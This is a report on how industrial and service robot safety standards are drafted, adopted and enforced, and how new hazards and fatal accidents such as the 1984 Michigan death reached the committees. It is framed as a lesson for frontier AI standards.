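# How robot safety standards take in new kinds of hazard, and what this means for frontier AI standards

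## What a safety standard is and who writes it

A safety standard is a document of agreed technical requirements for making a product or an activity safe, which many firms can apply in the same way. Makers of industrial robots have had one since 1986, when an American committee issued ANSI R15.06. The current international standard, ISO 10218, runs to more than 300 pages and covers details such as how fast an arm may move while a technician stands beside it. The people who write these standards work from the machines and accidents they know. The first committees did not plan for later robots that work next to people without a fence, connect to computer networks that an attacker can enter, make their own decisions, or walk on legs and fall over when somebody cuts the power. How later committees dealt with these hazards matters beyond robotics, because governments and companies have to decide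 whether the same kind of body can write safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a robot arm that can swing into a worker's head is a hazard even in an empty room. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A fence around the arm lowers the risk but doesn't remove the hazard. The procedure in ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, follows from this distinction (ISO, 2010). The designer identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and then reduces it.

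The procedure in ISO 12100 covers only harm to people and leaves out risks to property, domestic animals and the environment. This omission matters little for a welding robot, but it would matter a lot for a computer program whose mistakes mostly damage data and property.

### Committees, experts and votes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the member for the United States. Companies cannot join, so their engineers take part through their national body. The rules of procedure are in the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which ISO issues jointly with the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology.

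The members divide the work among technical committees, each with its own subject. ISO/TC 299 covers robotics. EuRobotics' *Standardisation Newsletter* (2016) reported that it was a subcommittee until the beginning of 2016, when ISO made it a full technical committee. ISO now lists 33 participating and 10 observing members, and defines the committee's field as robotics, excluding toys and military uses. Participating members must vote on every draft the committee puts to a ballot and contribute to meetings. Observers receive the papers and may comment. Each country has one vote, so Sweden, whose standards institute runs the committee's secretariat, has the same voting power as China.

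Working groups draft the standards. In TC 299, Working Group 3 covers industrial robots and Working Group 2 covers service robots, which work outside industry, often where the public can reach them. Participating countries appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than as national delegates. The convenor, who leads the group, must also set aside any national position, but this rule does not cover the convenor's ties to an employer. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* identifies Roberta Nelson Shea, Working Group 3's convenor, as global technical compliance officer at Universal Robots, a robot maker. The arrangement brings in people who know how robots fail, but it also lets a manufacturer's employee lead the drafting of requirements that the manufacturer will have to meet.

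The introduction to ISO 10218, which CSA Group's *CSA Z434-2026* (2026) reproduces, says that integrators (the firms that build a robot into a production line), health and safety authorities, employers and trade unions had the opportunity to take part in writing the standard, as well as robot makers. A group can use that opportunity only if someone pays for its experts' time and travel. Outside associations such as the International Federation of Robotics can send experts and comments, but they have no vote.

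An ISO standard needs consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement in which no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. The process must also try to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but agreement need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists and, case by case, whose opposition is weighty enough to matter. It must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it, but if that fails it may record the objection and carry on. No single company or country therefore holds a veto, though a determined group can delay a project. National ballots follow before a text becomes a standard.

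### From an international text to a national one

ISO's members have the right to republish any ISO standard as their own. The American robot safety standard, R15.06, predates ISO's first, issued in 1992, by six years, but since 2012 it has been an adoption of the international standard. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade association that absorbed the older Robotic Industries Association in 2021, develops R15.06. According to the foreword to the 2025 edition (A3, 2025), A3's subcommittee followed the ISO working group closely, supplied it with people and proposals, and then adopted both parts of the resulting ISO standard in full. A3 also added a third part for factories that use robots.

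Canada adopted the same two parts with what CSA Group calls "Canadian deviations", after its own technical committee reviewed and approved them. Adoption takes time even after the text is finished. ISO published its new edition in February 2025, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that month that both North American versions should follow within the year. The American version came out in September 2025, and the Canadian version is dated 2026.

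In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopts the ISO text as a European standard, EN ISO 10218, and national bodies such as Ireland's NSAI then issue that as a national standard. As a result, factories in Ohio and Cork work from nearly the same requirements, and anything Working Group 3 left out is missing in both places.

### Types A, B and C

Machine safety standards have three levels. *Laws and Regulations*, a guide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the usual definitions. A type-A standard contains basic concepts and design principles for all machinery; ISO 12100 is the one that matters for robots. A type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as noise or surface temperature, or one kind of safeguard, such as a guard or a two-hand control, across a wide range of machines. A type-C standard contains detailed requirements for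 one machine or group of machines. Both parts of ISO 10218 are type C. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including its tools, fences and sensors.

The rule on reduced speed shows how the levels fit together. Matthias Umbreit, who takes part in ISO/TC 299, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Part 2 requires every application to have a reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. That limit is specific to robots, but many machines need dependable control circuits, so the robot standard specifies how dependable the function's control circuit must be on a scale from ISO 13849-1, a type-B standard. The scale runs from a to e, and the robot standard sets d as the default. A designer may choose another level only after a more thorough risk assessment, with more paperwork.

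Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B one, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines that follow it. The specialists' judgement about their own machine thus overrides the general rule, which is sensible as long as they have thought of the danger in question. They record that judgement by listing or describing the significant hazards, which are those they found to need specific measures, and by stating which machines, places and dangers the standard does not cover.

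Industrial and service robots currently have separate type-C standards. The robot committee is also working one level up, on a type-B standard, ISO 25874, with safety requirements common to both. It was a working draft in April 2026.

### Why a voluntary document has force

ISO 10218 gets its force from the laws, inspections and agreements in which others use it. Publication alone doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. ISO sells Part 2 for 227 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025) and employs no inspectors.

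The European Union has the most formal arrangement. Its Machinery Directive of 2006 sets essential health and safety requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the detail. If the Commission finds that a standard meets the request, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. From that day, the authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer can choose another design, but must then show with its own evidence that the machine satisfies the law.

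The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave this status to the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, 19 months after ISO published them. Umbreit writes that an unresolved copyright question, arising from a European Court of Justice ruling, had put the citation in doubt. The status lasts in its present form only until 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive and the Commission's list of cited standards lapses. The Regulation offers the same presumption for standards that the Commission cites under it.

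The presumption covers only the dangers that the standard addresses. If the standard omits a danger, a manufacturer who follows every clause must still meet the general legal requirement for that danger, with no agreed way of doing so.

Robot standards have a looser role in American law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has no standard specifically for robots. OSHA's *Robotics* page directs employers to general rules, including those on guarding machines and isolating the power during maintenance. It also lists R15.06, Z434 and ISO 10218, noting that they are not OSHA regulations but provide guidance on protecting workers. The legal duty therefore comes from the general rules, but according to ANSI, regulators and auditors use R15.06 as a reference point in inspections.

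Contracts and lawsuits also give firms reasons to follow a standard. A buyer can write ISO 10218 into a purchase agreement, which contractually obliges the seller to conform. After an injury, a court may take a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer or employer would have done. ISO, which sells the standard, tells prospective buyers that it helps to reduce legal risks and potential liabilities, though conformity does not make a firm immune. Umbreit similarly advises factories that they will hardly be able to avoid the new editions, because they have a duty to keep up with the state of the art.

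### The documents and their editions

Four documents carry most of the history of robot safety standards.

| Document | Subject | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI R15.06 | Industrial robots (United States) | 1986, 1992, 1999, 2012, 2025 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (international) | 1992, 2006 (Part 1 only), 2011, 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Robots that share a workspace with people | 2016 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; in the revision, service robots generally | 2014; second edition at final draft in June 2026 |

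The American dates come from the publication history of ANSI/RIA (1999), the third edition of R15.06, and from A3's later announcements. ISO's first robot standard (ISO, 1992) stayed in force for 14 years, until Part 1 of ISO 10218 replaced it in May 2006. ISO published Part 2 in 2011, together with a revised Part 1. ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification (TS), which a standards body can publish before there is enough agreement or evidence for a full standard. In 2025 Working Group 3 moved most of the specification's content into Part 2 of ISO 10218. *Robotics*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the ISO 13482 revision to November 2021, and in June 2026 ISO still showed the new edition in the approval phase.

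The gaps between editions have grown. The first two American revisions took six and seven years, and the next two took 13 each. The documents have also become longer. By ANSI's count, Part 2 of ISO 10218 went from 72 pages in 2011 to 223 in 2025. A long gap does not prove that a committee reacted slowly to a particular danger. The danger may have appeared late in the period between editions, or the committee may have dealt with it in a separate document, as happened with ISO/TS 15066 in 2016.

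Not every change in a new edition concerns a new danger. A hazard class is a group of hazards that share a cause and need the same kind of protection, such as crushing or deliberate attack. It is new to a standard when the current edition contains no requirement for it, however long engineers have known about the danger. A robot that lifts twice the load can crush a worker more badly, but guards and speed limits still protect against it, so the committee may need only to change some numbers. The 2011 edition of Part 1 had no requirements for deliberate attack that the committee could adjust. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes of 2025, which include new requirements for cybersecurity to the extent that it affects the safety of the robot.

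## How a standard deals with hazards it does not list

A robot maker can address a danger that the robot standard does not cover without waiting for the next edition. ISO 12100 sets out a general procedure for assessing the risks of any machine, and a maker who follows it has to consider the dangers of the actual machine as well as those listed in the robot standard. A danger that no committee has discussed can therefore still lead to a design change, as long as somebody on the design team thinks of it.

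### The procedure in ISO 12100

The designer first sets the machine's limits, most of which ISO groups under use, space and time. They cover who will operate the machine and with what training, who else may come near it, how far its parts reach and how long they last. Use includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour. In its draft second edition, ISO (2025) gives examples such as carelessness, taking the path of least resistance and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. The draft leaves out illegal misuse, but designers must still consider cyber threats that could affect safety.

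The designer then identifies the hazards in every phase of the machine's life from transport to scrapping, in every task that people perform on it, and in both normal operation and malfunction. Under ISO 12100, the designer assumes that any hazard will sooner or later hurt someone if nobody takes protective measures, so even unlikely ones go on the list. An annex gives examples as prompts. The draft adds a new cause of malfunction, the unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence built into a machine. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) shows that the third draft, which went to a ballot in July 2026, still refers to such behaviour.

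For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could notice it and get away. Good data are scarce, so many designers work with categories instead of numbers. ISO's (2019) guide to applying ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, gives an example that combines two levels of severity, two of exposure, three of likelihood and two of avoidability into a risk index from 1 to 6, where 5 and 6 mean high risk. The manufacturer decides which index is acceptable, normally with a written justification.

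If the risk is too high, the designer must try three kinds of measure in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or makes it smaller, for example by limiting the force of a moving part or by making a gap too narrow for a finger.
2. Safeguards, such as fences and sensors that stop the machine, protect people from what the design could not remove.
3. Information for users, such as warnings and instructions, deals with the risk that remains.

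The order reflects experience. ISO explains in the draft that safety built into the machine is likely to last, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. A maker that could fit a fence therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual instead.

After each measure, the designer checks whether the risk has fallen far enough and whether the measure has created a new hazard. A safeguard can itself be a hazard, as in 1984, when a robot fatally pinned a worker against a steel safety pole. The designer repeats the process until the risk reduction is adequate, and documents the result. To be adequate, the reduction must at least meet legal requirements, taking the current state of the art into account. ISO notes that a once acceptable design may no longer be justifiable when technology allows an equivalent machine with less risk. The duty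 on designers can therefore become stricter without any change to the text of the standard.

### What a type-C standard adds

A robot maker rarely has to do all of this from the beginning. ISO treats a type-C standard as the result of a risk assessment that experts on the machine have already carried out. The draft of ISO 12100 has an annex, which ISO earlier published as a separate report, that describes how to use one. The maker looks for a type-C standard and checks that its scope includes the machine and that it covers all the machine's significant hazards. If it does, the maker applies its requirements and need not estimate and evaluate each listed risk again. The maker follows the full procedure for any hazard the standard does not cover, or for the whole machine if no type-C standard exists.

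The first edition of Part 1 of ISO 10218, *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), lists significant hazards in an annex but does not cover every hazard. It excludes noise, on the ground that a robot without its tools and surrounding equipment is not yet the final machine. ISO promised to cover noise in Part 2, which it published five years later. The 2006 edition also warns that uses such as welding and laser cutting may create additional hazards.

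ISO 13482:2014 has a similar list. The 2019 guide recommends using it as a checklist but calls it "not exhaustive", and refers makers to the broader list in ISO 12100 for less common hazards. For each listed hazard, ISO 13482 sets out measures in the same order as ISO 12100, with safe design first, then safeguards, then information. A maker may choose other measures if they are appropriate.

In EU law, the presumption of conformity covers only the hazards a standard lists, because the committee has not judged hazards it did not assess. Even for listed hazards, a type-C standard confers the presumption only if the manufacturer has determined that the standard's scope and significant hazards match the actual machine, according to the official guide to the Machinery Directive, which ISO quotes in the draft. Following ISO 12100 does not extend the presumption to unlisted hazards, because that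 standard alone does not give a full presumption.

Governments can also narrow the presumption for a standard they otherwise accept. The UK government (2026) keeps its own list for Great Britain. The list includes a standard for high-pressure water jet machines, but the government withholds the presumption for four legal requirements.

### Searching for what nobody has listed

A checklist only helps an assessor find hazards that someone has already put on it. ISO 12100 lets designers choose how to search for hazards and refers them to a technical report, ISO (2012), which includes advice on assessing risk as a team. HAZOP and STPA are two of the best-known methods for finding unlisted hazards more systematically. A robot that has to board a lift shows how they work.

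Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the 1960s. A team divides the system or its operation into parts and writes down what should happen in each. When a robot boards an elevator, for example, it should drive through the open doors and stop fully inside the car. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of", "late" and "other than", to each intended action. For "part of", the team might consider a robot that stops halfway and blocks the doors, and for "late", doors that close on it. "Other than" might lead somebody to ask what happens if the landing doors open and the car is not there. For every deviation that could really occur, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing protection.

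Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for systems in which software and people control a process together. The analysts first state which losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and with which feedback. They then take each command, such as the robot's command to drive forward, and ask four questions:

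- Could it be dangerous if the command does not come?
- Could it be dangerous if it does come?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it stop too soon or last too long?

Finally, they ask why this might happen. Suppose the lift controller sends an "arrived" signal when the car reaches the floor, but the robot's software takes the signal to mean that the doors are open. Both machines work as designed, but the robot drives into a closed door.

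HAZOP can also find this problem if the team asks the right question about the signal. STPA leads to it more directly because the analysts examine the exchange of commands and feedback even when no part has failed. In both methods, the team first decides what belongs to the system. If it leaves the lift out of the diagram, neither the guide words nor the four questions will prompt it to consider the lift.

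### A delivery robot in a lift

ISO 13482:2014 had no clause on lifts. The 2019 guide works through the example of a mobile robot that fetches objects for elderly people at home. It restricts the robot to flat ground without steps and to harmless objects, partly to keep other hazards out of the assessment. Makers may set such limits, and doing so can be a sensible way to reduce risk. But if a firm wants a similar robot to deliver parcels in a block of flats, riding the lift is part of the intended use, and the firm cannot exclude it.

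The 2014 edition would have helped in part, because the firm could apply its requirements for speed control, obstacle avoidance, contact force and autonomous decisions inside a lift. But the firm had to work out alone how the lift changes the risk. A person who sees the robot coming can usually step aside in a corridor, but in a lift car they may have a wall behind them. The designer may then have to rate avoidance as "impossible" rather than "possible", which gives the same collision a higher risk index.

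The firm might have the robot enter only an empty lift car. This removes most of the danger at boarding, but passengers can still get in at the next floor, so the designer still has to assess the shared ride. While it waits for an empty car, the robot may also block people coming out. Stopping is the usual response to a fault, but a robot that stops in the doorway can trap passengers behind it. The guide allows ways other than a protective stop to reach a safe state, but it does not explain what a robot should do in a lift, or what signals its maker should expect from another company's lift controller.

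The revised draft that went to a vote in August 2024, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), lists robots working with lifts among its main changes. The new clause is in the chapter on safety-related control systems and takes up less than a page. A two-page annex gives an example of how to evaluate the safety of robots that board lifts. The annex is informative, so a maker may use other tests. The draft also refers to an existing ISO specification on lift safety, which gives robot firms knowledge they may not have.

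The addition is small and covers a common situation, but the draft came ten years after the first edition. In the meantime, the general procedure allowed firms to build such robots without breaking the standard, but it left each firm to decide for itself what was safe enough. Building owners also had no agreed requirements on lifts to use when comparing two robots.

### Where self-assessment fails

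Lifts are a fairly easy case, because anyone who watches a robot board one will think of closing doors and trapped passengers. The procedure is weakest when the assessors have never seen anything like the hazard. If nobody thinks of it, nobody will estimate its risk, add a safeguard or write a warning. The documentation will still look complete to a reviewer who reads nothing else, and the first sign of the omission may be an accident. Longer lists of prompts help, and UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, relies on them heavily, but somebody still has to think of each prompt.

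A manufacturer can also list a hazard in the file but underestimate its risk, and then the protection is too weak. It has a commercial reason to choose "unlikely" over "frequent" if the lower category avoids the need for an expensive sensor. ISO 13482 recommends how dependable the control circuit for each safety function should be, and the ISO guide allows a manufacturer to go below that level for substantial, documented reasons. Even an honest designer has little evidence for estimating the risks of a new kind of robot. ISO 12100 rightly warns that a lack of accidents is not evidence of low risk, but it doesn't supply a better figure. Because the estimate is written down, an inspector or a court can at least challenge a specific claim later.

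A machine's category determines whether anyone outside the firm checks the work before the machine goes on sale. The draft minutes of the European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) summarise the rules in the new Machinery Regulation, which has two lists of higher-risk machinery. For the stricter list, a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a government, must always take part. For the other list, makers may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply officially cited standards that cover all the relevant requirements, so a hazard missing from those standards can bring in an outside assessor. For machinery on neither list, the maker can declare conformity alone, even if the standard leaves a hazard out. A mistake by the maker can then stay in the product until an inspector finds it or somebody gets hurt.

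European Union law accounts for some of these weaknesses. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), machinery with a serious inherent risk belongs on the stricter list if it also meets one of four conditions. Two concern novelty: no official standards or specifications cover the relevant requirements, or risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. The other two concern experience: risks that remained after protective measures have repeatedly caused serious accidents, or the standards have been repeatedly misapplied.

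Evidence of how often makers' own assessments miss a hazard is hard to obtain, because accident figures must first separate accidents caused by faults in design or conformity assessment from those caused by misuse. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, the construction-equipment association's account of the group's April 2026 meeting, reports that participants wanted to make this distinction but noted the limits of the EU-level data for doing so.

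## Which accidents put a hazard before a committee

In 1984, while an American committee was drafting the first edition of R15.06, a robot pinned an operator against a safety pole, and he died. His death is the best documented of the early cases, so it is a good test of the common belief that deaths prompt safety standards.

### The death in Michigan

The company had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, two of which it had automated with robots. One of the robots, a hydraulic model bought second-hand, took a casting out of the machine, dipped it into a tank and placed it in a press that trimmed off the excess metal. Its 27 programmed steps took about a minute. A safety rail ran along two sides of the robot's working area, and opening the gate in the rail stopped the robot. But the rail left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends, wide enough to walk through. The company had also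 put up a four-inch-thick steel pole to block the arm if it moved erratically.

*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reconstructs a fatal accident on Saturday 21 July. The operator was 34, had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished the robot maker's one-week course three weeks before. At about one in the afternoon, he entered the robot's working area while it was running. Nobody saw him go in, but he had an air hose with him, and several colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The man at the next machine could not see the area, but after the hose had hissed steadily for 10 to 15 minutes, he went to look. He found the operator slumped but upright between a pole and the rear of the robot.

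The robot had stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest because it had not finished its programmed movement. Co-workers tried several times to move it with its teach pendant, the hand-held unit for programming a robot. The director of manufacturing then freed him with a pendant from another robot. The man died in hospital five days later. The medical examiner found no sign of crushing; the pressure had stopped his heart and breathing, and his brain did not recover.

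CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) reports that neither the operator nor his colleagues seem to have recognised that the pole and the moving rear of the robot formed a pinch point, a gap in which a machine can trap a person. Sanderson and colleagues add that the management had not seen it either. People watched the arm, and the rear was outside the arm's working zone.

The investigators nevertheless thought the man's own behaviour may have been the major factor, since his trainers and colleagues had warned him to stay out. That judgement is hard to accept as it stands, because the warnings were about the running robot in general and nobody had noticed the trap. The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps.

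### From a coroner to the safety agencies

The case reached federal researchers because a county coroner chose to report it. Coroners and medical examiners voluntarily reported deaths involving products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which passed the work-related ones to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute for workplace safety. State officials had already investigated, but their task was to enforce the law. About a month after the accident, NIOSH sent an epidemiologist, a mechanical engineer and a safety engineer, who needed the employer's cooperation to see the site. If either the coroner or the company had declined to help, other factories might not have learned about the danger of the pole. AI incident reporting has the same weakness where it is voluntary.

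In December 1984, five months after the accident, NIOSH published *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, a short alert that ISHN's *How to work safely with robots* (2018) reprints in full. The alert recommends fences with interlocked gates, and backup sensors that stop the robot when somebody crosses the barrier. Drawing directly on the accident, it also recommends that employers leave enough clearance around every moving part of the robot and put barriers between the robot and freestanding objects such as posts. Other recommendations cover training, supervision, lighting, floor markings and the presence of a second worker who can switch the robot off.

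The alert asks company managers, trade journal editors, robot designers and inspectors to act on this advice, but does not mention the committee that was writing the national standard. In their later article, Sanderson and colleagues went further and advised against safety posts altogether. They also suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction, which one American manufacturer had already developed.

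### Earlier deaths and the accident surveys

CDC called the Michigan case the first documented robot death in the United States, but an earlier one had happened in the same state. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the first to 1979, at a car plant. This was Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, where a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept working. Nobody found him for 30 minutes. Five years later, government researchers apparently did not know about the case.

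An even earlier death occurred in Japan in 1978, when a worker reached for a badly made piece on a conveyor with both hands and tripped a switch that started the robot, which caught him from behind. Sanderson and colleagues describe four Japanese deaths, drawing on a July 1983 article in an American safety magazine. In all four, as in Michigan, an experienced worker went into the robot's area to deal with a problem, and the robot came from behind and pushed him against another piece of equipment. American safety engineers could therefore have read about trapping a year before the die-cast operator died, but the Michigan accident was new in that a safeguard had created the trap.

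Five deaths are too few to show how often each kind of accident happens. Surveys that included injuries gave a fuller picture. Jones (1986) brings the main surveys together in *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London.

| Survey | Period | Cases | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Research Institute of Industrial Safety | published 1977 | 18 accidents | 12 happened during programming, manual control, installation, adjustment or repair |
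| Sweden, metalworkers' union | 1976 to mid-1978 | 15 accidents | the robot often trapped a worker who was inside the barrier |
| Japan, Ministry of Labour | 1978 to mid-1982 | 11 accidents, two of them fatal, and 37 near-accidents | 33 of the near-accidents fell in the last year and a half |
| Sweden, National Board of Occupational Safety and Health | 1979 to 1983 | 36 accidents | 14 happened during adjustments in operation and 15 during repair, programming and similar work |

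The accident figures are rough. The Japanese ministry surveyed 190 plants with more than 4,300 robots, but all 11 accidents came from six plants, which suggests that others may not have reported theirs. Countries also disagreed about which machines counted as robots. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) points out that 28 of the 36 later Swedish cases involved simple manipulators that mainly moved material, so the results may not apply to more complex robots. It also gives the best early accident rate. The Swedish union's 15 accidents occurred with 270 robots over two and a half years, or one accident per 45 robots per year. The rate for industrial presses, until then the most dangerous industrial machines, was one per 50. A later Swedish study found only one accident per 100 robots per year, but reported that data were missing.

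Even so, the surveys showed that most of the injured had a reason to be near the robot, which the deaths alone could easily hide. According to CDC, unauthorised entry, the obvious explanation in Michigan, accounted for only 11 per cent of the injuries in the Japanese survey of 1977 and 5 per cent in a Swedish one. Many of the injured needed the robot switched on to do their work, and a higher fence does not protect a programmer who has to stand inside it.

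Japanese researchers also placed less blame on workers. In a collection of 350 robot incidents that Jones cites, mechanical or electrical problems caused about 82 per cent and operator error 18 per cent. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011) attributes more than half of robot accidents in Japanese investigations to faults in the control system's electronic circuits. If these figures are right, training can prevent only a minority of accidents, and preventing the rest depends on the robot's design.

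### What the first American standard owed to the death

The committee's work began before the Michigan death. Franklin writes in *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards* that A3 has developed robot safety standards since 1982, when it was still the Robotic Industries Association (RIA). The exact date of the subcommittee's first meeting is unclear, but the association had a confidential draft by 1984. ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992), its record for the standard, dates the first edition to 13 June 1986, 23 months after the accident.

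The Ford death of 1979 came before 1982, so it may have helped to start the work, but no known document connects the two. The expected growth in the number of robots is a more likely cause. American workplaces had about 6,200 robots in 1982, and one car company expected to have more than 21,000 by 1990. Japan also fits this explanation better than the one based on deaths. The Japanese survey of 1977 appeared in a conference paper a year before the first death on the ministry's list, and the paper's title already refers to draft safety requirements for robots.

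It is harder to establish whether the committee changed its draft because of the Michigan case, since outsiders can compare only the sentences that somebody quoted. Sanderson and colleagues at NIOSH had a copy of the draft by November 1985, when a journal accepted their article and the standard was not yet approved. They quote the draft's principle that safeguards should match the type and level of hazard, and its requirement that every robot "capable of hazardous motion" must have a slow speed. Helander and Karwan quote the final text, which applies the requirement to all robots and limits the slow speed to 10 inches (25 centimetres) per second, even after a single foreseeable malfunction.

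This clause addresses the danger described in the surveys, where people worked close to a live robot. It would not have saved the die-cast operator, because his robot was running its normal production cycle. Even if the committee tightened the clause after July 1984, his death was probably not the reason.

Accident data also did little to determine the American speed limit. Helander and Karwan call the limit "clearly arbitrary" and write that members of the American committees acknowledged this. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, had proposed 6 inches per second, based on industry experience and foreign advice. Japan recommended 14 centimetres per second after an experiment in which a robot unexpectedly moved towards people who had pressed the button to raise it. They took 0.53 seconds on average to release the button, but the researchers allowed for a much slower reaction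 of 1.42 seconds. In that time, a robot would travel about 20 centimetres at the Japanese speed and about 36 at the American limit. The current ISO 10218 nevertheless keeps the American figure as its reduced-speed limit.

The Michigan death's influence is clearest in government guidance. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), issued a little over three years after the death, cites both the NIOSH alert and the new standard, and advises installers not to create pinch points between robots and fixed objects. Its list of ten typical accidents includes an operator pinned between the back of a robot and a safety pole. Seven of the other nine match cases in the Japanese ministry's survey, so most of the examples for American inspectors came from a foreign accident series.

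### Later deaths and unchanged texts

Secondary sources disagree about how many people robots have killed in the United States. The best count, by Layne, is 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots. Layne searched its descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He thinks the result is probably too low, because some descriptions were brief and his search left out terms such as "manipulator".

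Counts that used other methods reached different totals. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that NIOSH researchers had identified 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than Layne found and over a shorter period. A looser definition of a robot could explain the difference, but the article does not describe the method. A search of OSHA's incident reports for 1984 to 2013 found 37 robot accidents, 27 of them fatal. Layne's figure is preferable because he explains his method and used a census that draws on death certificates, medical examiners and news reports as well as government records.

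In Layne's data, the number of deaths barely changes over time, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year over roughly the same time. Robots operating under their own power struck the victim in 32 of the 41 cases, and 24 of the descriptions mention maintenance. The early surveys found the same pattern around 1980.

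Because the deaths followed a stable pattern, we can check whether they changed the standard. Layne counts 18 deaths from 1998 to 2007. Fryman (2010), in *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised*, records that the 1999 edition of R15.06 was reaffirmed in 2009, so it stayed in force with its requirements unchanged. The committee may still have considered the deaths. If a maintenance worker dies because nobody cut the power, and the rules already require somebody to cut it, the accident is a reason for better enforcement or for a machine that is easier to service safely, rather than evidence that a requirement is missing.

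The reaction to a death in Germany followed this reasoning. In June 2015 a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal crushed a contractor who was helping to install it, and newspapers around the world reported the case. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports that Patrick Davison, who directed standards development at the RIA, responded by pointing to existing provisions on isolating hazardous energy, safeguarding, risk assessment and training. He also said that serious accidents usually happen during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting, and that the industry did not talk about this enough.

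The next edition of ISO 10218 came out almost ten years later. While the committee was finishing it, Franklin listed functional safety (the dependability of control systems that protect people), cybersecurity and collaborative robots among the main changes. She did not mention Baunatal or any other accident. The third part of the American edition could help maintenance workers, but Franklin gave a procedural reason for it. ISO does not allow its standards to contain requirements for users, so the Americans had to write their own.

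### The signals that committees acted on

The robot committees have responded more reliably to new products and to requests from makers and users than to deaths. In the foreword to *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999), the Robotic Industries Association attributes the changes in that edition to public comments and an extensive review by its subcommittee, and names no accident. One of the main changes was to add specific clearance requirements for people who program a robot or check its program from inside the fence. NIOSH had asked for adequate clearance 15 years earlier. Accidents may well have prompted some of the comments, but they influenced the standard through people who were already taking part in the standards process.

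Risk assessment by task entered the standards by such a route. General Motors and the United Auto Workers, the car workers' union, developed the method in the late 1990s. Assessors start by listing every job that people do on the machine, including clearing jams and repairing faults, rather than by listing the machine's hazards. They then ask how much power each job needs. Mike Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told Anandan that the company and the union brought the method into American machine safety standards and that it now appears throughout the RIA and ISO standards. Taubitz is not a neutral source, but the 1999 edition does have a separate clause on risk assessment that begins with identifying tasks, and both General Motors and the union had seats on the committee that approved it.

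The committee could also respond to users' needs with a new document when it saw no reason to revise the standard. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety*, the committee reviewed the 1999 edition and noticed that readers could take it to discourage programming several robots inside one fenced area. Factories wanted to do this, so the committee started a technical report explaining how.

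Mobile robots needed a new standard. Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety Standards Development for Mobile Robots* recounts that in 2015 an exploratory group compared R15.06 with the standard for driverless industrial vehicles and found gaps and overlaps. The work started because companies were already selling mobile robots, and a new committee published the first part of R15.08 in late 2020. Security researchers later provided another kind of signal when they showed, before anyone had been hurt, that they could take control of robots.

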